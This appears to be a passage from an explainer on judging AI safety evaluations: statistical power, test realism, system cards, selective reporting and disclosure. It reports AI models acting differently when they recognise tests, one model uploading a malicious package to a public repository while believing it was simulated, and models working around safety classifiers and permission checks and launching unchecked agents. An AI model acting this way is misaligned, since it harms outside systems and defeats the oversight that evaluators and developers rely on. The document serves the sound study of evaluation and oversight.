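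*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that evaluation awareness has influenced the results of alignment tests. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes an outside evaluator who declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. An "unresolved" verdict is reasonable in such a case, even if the model passed every test.

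### Mistaking real systems for a simulation

A model can also mistake real use for a test. In the security exercises that Anthropic assessed in September 2026, Claude models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to it. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software repository, and 15 outside computers installed it.

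The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it wasn't. Anthropic later showed each piece of evidence separately to other copies of the model, which judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly treated the evidence as real in only 1% of its actions.

Anthropic also replayed parts of the incident with altered evidence. When the signs of a real system were made clearer just before the model committed to uploading the package, the share of replays in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It went ahead about 45% of the time with or without the clearer signs. Only an explicit message that the target was on the public internet stopped the original plan every time, and in 22% of those replays the model still looked for a simulated way to upload the package.

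A model that recognises its target is real may still cause harm. When Anthropic questioned Claude Opus 4.7 about another of the incidents, the model identified the target as a real company 89% of the time, but 75% of the time it also said it had permission to access the company's system.

Anthropic then built simulated versions of the exercise. Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only when their reasoning described the environment as simulated. These rates may therefore overstate how often the models would harm systems they recognise as real. But the original incident shows that a model can be wrong about whether a system is real, so a failure in a recognisable test still deserves investigation.

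The medicines assistant could make a similar mistake if a pharmacy accidentally left the words "training mode" in the live app's instructions. It might then treat its users as imaginary and skip a warning about an overdose. The evaluator can check for this by asking the same dosing questions with and without those words.

### Making tests harder to recognise

Realistic tests are difficult to build. Anthropic notes that its automated tester has to create an environment that a well-behaved model would treat as real, but messages supposedly written by people can sound machine-written. Kovařík and colleagues instead suggest restricting real use so that it matches the tests. For example, the medicines assistant could accept questions only through a form with boxes for age, weight and medicine. The evaluator could then fill in the same form, although returning users or live database checks might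 still show the system that it is in real use.

Replaying real conversations removes many of the cues that can reveal an artificial test. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5-series models showed signs of evaluation awareness about as often in deployment simulations as in real traffic, and far less often than in traditional evaluations.

Replaying real conversations may still leave traces of the model that wrote the earlier replies. Li and colleagues replaced up to nine messages at the end of real conversations, but the identity of the original model explained 8% to 11% of the variation in how test-like the conversations seemed. They recommend using conversations from the same family of models as the one under test. A developer replaying logs from its model's previous version already does this, but an outside evaluator using public conversations may not be able to. Replayed conversations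 also can't include attacks that no user has tried yet.

Researchers with access to a model's internals can try to suppress its awareness of being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes work by Hua and colleagues (2025), who trained a model to act differently when it recognised a test. Adjusting its internal activity made it behave in tests as it did with real users. Anthropic used a similar method on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the measured rate of misalignment rose from 0% to about 8%. Outside evaluators often lack this access, and a model that stops mentioning a test may still recognise it.

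An evaluator without such access can still measure how much a cue changes behaviour by asking realistic questions with and without a line announcing a safety test. The questions should come from real conversations where possible, because the comparison may show no difference if the model already detects that both versions are tests.

The cost of this check depends on how common the behaviour is. An 80% chance of detecting a rise in refusals from 76% to 90% requires only about 90 requests of each kind. The same chance of detecting a fall in dangerous dosing answers from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000 requires about 37,000 questions of each kind. At 15 cents each, those 74,000 questions would cost about $11,100, more than half of the $20,000 budget for the medicines assistant.

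## Judging a published evaluation by its choice of tests

A hospital considering buying the medicines assistant will probably run few tests of its own. It will read the developer's report and decide how far to believe it. For leading models, that report is usually a system card, which the developer publishes with the model to describe its tests and their results.

### What recent system cards report

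Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long. The table gives some of the safety results from its summary.

| Test | Anthropic's conclusion | Form of claim |
|---|---|---|
| Single harmful requests | Undesirable answers somewhat more often than recent Claude models | Comparison |
| Harmless requests on sensitive subjects | The model rarely refused | Low rate of refusals |
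| Conversations over several turns | About as good as Claude Mythos 5 | Comparison |
| Hidden instructions planted in material that an agent reads | Its most robust model so far on an outside benchmark | Comparison |
| Influence campaigns run by the model | Inconclusive | None |
| Attempts to get past Fable 5.1's safeguards | No evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak | Resistance to attack |

Anthropic ran most of its evaluations itself. Outside evaluators also tested several versions of the model, some with harmlessness training and some without.

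The summary gives no counts for any of these results, and this matters most for the comparisons. Suppose a developer sends 500 harmful requests to each of two versions, and the true failure rate has doubled from 1% to 2%. A standard one-sided test at the 5% level would miss the change more than 60% of the time, and the developer could then honestly report that the new version did about as well as the old one. Anthropic makes the same kind of claim when it reports that Claude Opus 5 was comparable to Claude Opus 4.8 across its tests of harmful requests, child safety and users' wellbeing.

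The tests with harmless requests, like XSTest, measure over-refusal, so an assistant that answered every question would do very well even if half its answers were wrong. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 makes the same division, reporting harmful and benign requests separately. A hospital that looked only for the word "benign" could easily conclude that someone had checked the ordinary answers for mistakes.

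Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 inside the company comes closer to a sample of ordinary use. It caught the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and occasionally starting other agents with the checks turned off. These cases made up fewer than 1 in 10,000 monitored completions. That rate includes only the cases the monitoring caught, so if it missed half of them, the upper bound would be 1 in 5,000. Anthropic also found that the model is among the most capable it has tested at completing covert side tasks without detection, so a reader would want to know how often the monitors catch planted cases.

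An evaluation that reports no critical jailbreaks is more reassuring when more independent campaigns looked for them. The 95% upper bound on the chance that such a campaign succeeds is 63% after three unsuccessful campaigns and about 10% after 29. The evaluation may still have found less serious jailbreaks.

Anthropic was more careful about influence campaigns. A version of the model without safeguards scored in the range the company associates with a harmful level of manipulation. But the test seemed saturated (scores were too close to the maximum to be informative), and its targets were simulated people. Anthropic therefore called the result inconclusive, as an evaluator should when a test can't settle the claim.

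For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI instead combined the difficult requests from real traffic and the simulated coding deployment described earlier.

### Which system took the test

A result for one version of a product may not apply to the version people use. For example, Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) continues this arrangement. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reviews a card for those models that still covers cyber, harmlessness and agent tests, along with a report by the outside evaluator METR on the model's capabilities.

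The September card reports that the model rarely refused harmless requests, based on tests of Mythos 5.1. The general public gets Fable 5.1, which has additional classifiers that Anthropic acknowledges will still block some harmless uses. The Mythos refusal rate may therefore understate how often Fable blocks harmless requests. For harmful requests about biology or hacking, the Mythos results probably make Fable look less safe than it is, because Fable's safeguards should stop some requests that Mythos would answer.

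Outside testers ran into a similar problem with Claude Fable 5. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, prompts that the safeguards flagged never reached Fable 5. In Anthropic's apps, Claude Opus 4.8 answered them instead, and Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log entry, not in the answer. Testers who used the API got a refusal and had to decide whether to count it as a failure or send the prompt to Opus 4.8.

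Suppose a tester sends 1,000 attack prompts, the safeguards flag 400, and the main model gives 6 dangerous answers to the other 600. The main model's harm rate is 1% on the prompts it received. If the product refuses every flagged prompt, its harm rate is 0.6%. If a second model answers the flagged prompts and gives 8 dangerous answers, the product's rate is 1.4%. All three figures are correct, but a hospital needs the rate for the product it would install.

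### How an outside evaluator chose its tests

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, launched a safety index on 1 December 2026 to help users and decision-makers choose between models (*Toward a safer future*, 2026). The index measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. It uses four public evaluations and the company's own adversarial set, which tests whether refusals hold up against common attack techniques.

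These tests are a sensible choice for comparing models. Including harmless requests prevents a model from getting a high score by refusing everything, and a privately built set may reveal whether a model has learned the public tests. But testing with common attack techniques reveals little about how a model would handle a skilled attacker who adapts to each reply. The index also can't support a claim about dosing mistakes.

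A reader should look at the separate scores as well as the index. If an index gave equal weight to refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, a model that refused everything and a model that refused nothing would both score 50%.

Using the same tests for every model also limits a developer's freedom to pick flattering ones. In *HELM Safety*, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) complained that developers mostly reported narrow and idiosyncratic sets of safety benchmarks. They cited a count that found evaluators of the leading models had, by March 2024, used only 12 of the 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018. They responded by running the same five benchmarks on 24 models.

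Selective reporting can make a useless upgrade look like an improvement. Suppose two versions of the medicines assistant are equally safe, and the new one has an even chance of scoring higher on each of 20 independent benchmarks. It has a 99.4% chance of scoring higher on at least five. A developer that publishes only five of those results can claim an improvement on every benchmark it reports. The reader therefore needs to know how many tests the developer ran, as well as the published results.

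### What guidance asks for

Anthropic tells people who build on its models to design tests that match the mix of tasks in real use and to add edge cases. Its criteria for good evaluations ask evaluators to compare simulated users with real usage where possible, involve experts in borderline cases, and report how often graders agree with human experts. Anthropic also suggests scoring with a different model from the ones being tested.

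The two sets of advice conflict on how to spend money. The advice for developers is to use many automatically graded questions, even if the grading is somewhat less accurate, rather than a few that people grade well. That works when failures are common. When the harm rate is near 1 in 1,000, the automatic grader's false alarms can outnumber the real failures, however many questions there are.

According to Anthropic's November 2026 recommendations, a safety claim is only as sound as the evaluation behind it, and evaluations also help the company decide whether a model is ready for release and what its next round of safety training should focus on. The same questions shouldn't be used for both decisions, because the release decision needs questions that the training didn't use.

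Official guidance differs mainly in its legal force. The EU's AI Act legally requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them and to conduct and document adversarial testing. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way to show compliance. It calls for rigorous, reproducible evaluations that give information about behaviour outside the test, generally with independent evaluators taking part. Anthropic lists the code and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act among the regimes its compliance framework covers.

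In its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asks organisations to test systems under conditions similar to deployment, document their test sets and measures, and record how far the results generalise. AISI's account of safety cases, described earlier, is also non-binding.

The EU's code, NIST's framework and AISI's account all tie testing to a context of use. None of them gives a formula for discounting similar test cases, so a developer could follow all three and still count 50 rewordings of one question as 50 trials. They also give no formula for combining benign and adversarial results that share a weakness.

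### A checklist for readers

Kaur proposes a reporting template with 22 fields for each type of harm and argues that developers already have the data to fill it in. They do have the counts and the number of answers per prompt, but some other fields require extra tests on a negative control. Others require data that the developer may not have, such as a large collection of real attacks or, after a clean result, the intra-cluster correlation.

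In a preliminary review of nine developer disclosures, Kaur found only one reported outcome for a yes-or-no harm that gave exact numbers of both failures and trials. None of the nine described how the test cases depended on one another. The disclosures, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, date from 2023 to May 2025, so the review is a poor guide to what these companies publish now. *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* made a related argument about tests of dangerous abilities: the results often look like signs of strong abilities, and companies usually fail to explain why they should count as evidence of safety.

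Eight checks are enough to judge a published evaluation by its choice of tests. The right-hand column applies them to the result in Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2. The card is old, but it gives exact counts, which most of the nine documents lacked.

| Check | What the reader needs | Claude 2 result |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The harm, and a limit or a stated attacker | An answer judged more harmful than a fixed refusal |
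| Population of uses | Where the cases came from | A held-out set of prompts |
| Trial unit | Question, answer or whole campaign | Prompt, with five answers to each |
| Counts | Exact failures and trials in that unit | 4 of 328 |
| Similarity between cases | Groups of related cases, and how alike their results are | Not given |
| Controls | Results on systems known to be unsafe and acceptable | None in Kaur's account |
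| Stopping rule | The planned number of tests, and any earlier attempts | None in Kaur's account |
| Claim supported | A sentence no stronger than the other rows allow | An upper limit for similar prompts |

The strongest claim the results support is that, with 95% confidence, fewer than 2.8% of prompts like these would get at least one answer in five that the graders would judge more harmful than a standard refusal. This assumes that a prompt counted as a failure if any of its five answers did, and that the 328 results were independent.

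The result is good evidence against high failure rates but weak evidence about low ones. The likelihood ratio for a failure rate of 5% of prompts against a rate of 1% is about 0.001, or roughly 10 bits in favour of the lower rate. For 2% against 1%, the ratio is 0.60, which is less than 1 bit. If results on similar prompts were correlated enough to give a design effect of 2, the margin of error would be about 40% wider.

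The card also says that for one of the four prompts, an attack disrupted the model in about half of the sampled answers, which means two or three out of five. If each of the other three prompts produced between one and five bad answers, the total was between 5 and 18 out of 1,640, or 0.3% to 1.1% of answers, compared with the earlier range of 4 to 20 bad answers.

These figures don't measure the harm rate for ordinary users, because the prompts were not a random sample of real use. The figures also don't show how the model would fare against an attacker who adapts to its replies. A buyer should ask whether Anthropic had used the same prompts on earlier versions of Claude 2.

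The checks also help with results that have no numbers. Batalis compares reading an evaluation to reading a biology paper whose evidence that a treatment suppresses the production of a protein is that treated cells contain less of it. The cells might instead be breaking the protein down faster. Similarly, an assistant that gives fewer dangerous answers under attack might just be refusing more questions of every kind.

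### What developers keep secret

Developers have good reasons to withhold some details. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information about its safety work could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* gives similar reasons for its redactions, though all full-time employees can read the full version. Evaluators also have a reason to keep test questions secret, because a developer could train its model to pass them.

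These reasons are strongest for the wording of a successful attack and for questions that the evaluator plans to use again. They are much weaker for counts. An evaluator of the medicines assistant could publish the following without revealing a single question:

"We drew 15,000 questions at random from last year's app logs, asked each once in a new conversation, and had a pharmacist check every flagged answer. Six answers were dangerous. We fixed the number of questions in advance, and this was the first version we tested."

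If the judge missed no dangerous answers, the 95% upper bound on the harm rate is 0.079%, or about 1 in 1,270, which supports the claim that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. Neither an attacker nor a competitor would learn much from this result.

Whether to publish failure rates for particular subjects or attacks is a harder question. If a developer reveals that its safeguards fail 8% of the time on one subject and 0.1% on the others, attackers will know where to concentrate. The developer could reasonably delay publishing these rates until it has fixed the weakness, but it can still publish the total number of attempts.

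Outside evaluators can check some of what the public can't see. Anthropic has started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. This is an improvement on 2024, when, according to Kaiyom and colleagues, outsiders had no way to corroborate evaluators' pre-release tests. But access doesn't guarantee good tests, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) suggests. Apollo Research warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators have too few resources or their findings have little influence on decisions. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about the state of the science and the field's independence. A reader can reasonably expect an evaluator with privileged access to publish the same eight items, with secret details removed.

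Kaur recommends that developers register their sampling strategy and decision criteria before deciding on a release, and that independent bodies keep test sets under controlled access. A developer can commit to a secret test set by publishing its cryptographic hash, a short code that would change if anyone altered a question. An auditor who later receives the questions can check that they match the code, which shows that the developer didn't swap in easier questions after seeing the results. The auditor still has to judge whether the original questions were good.
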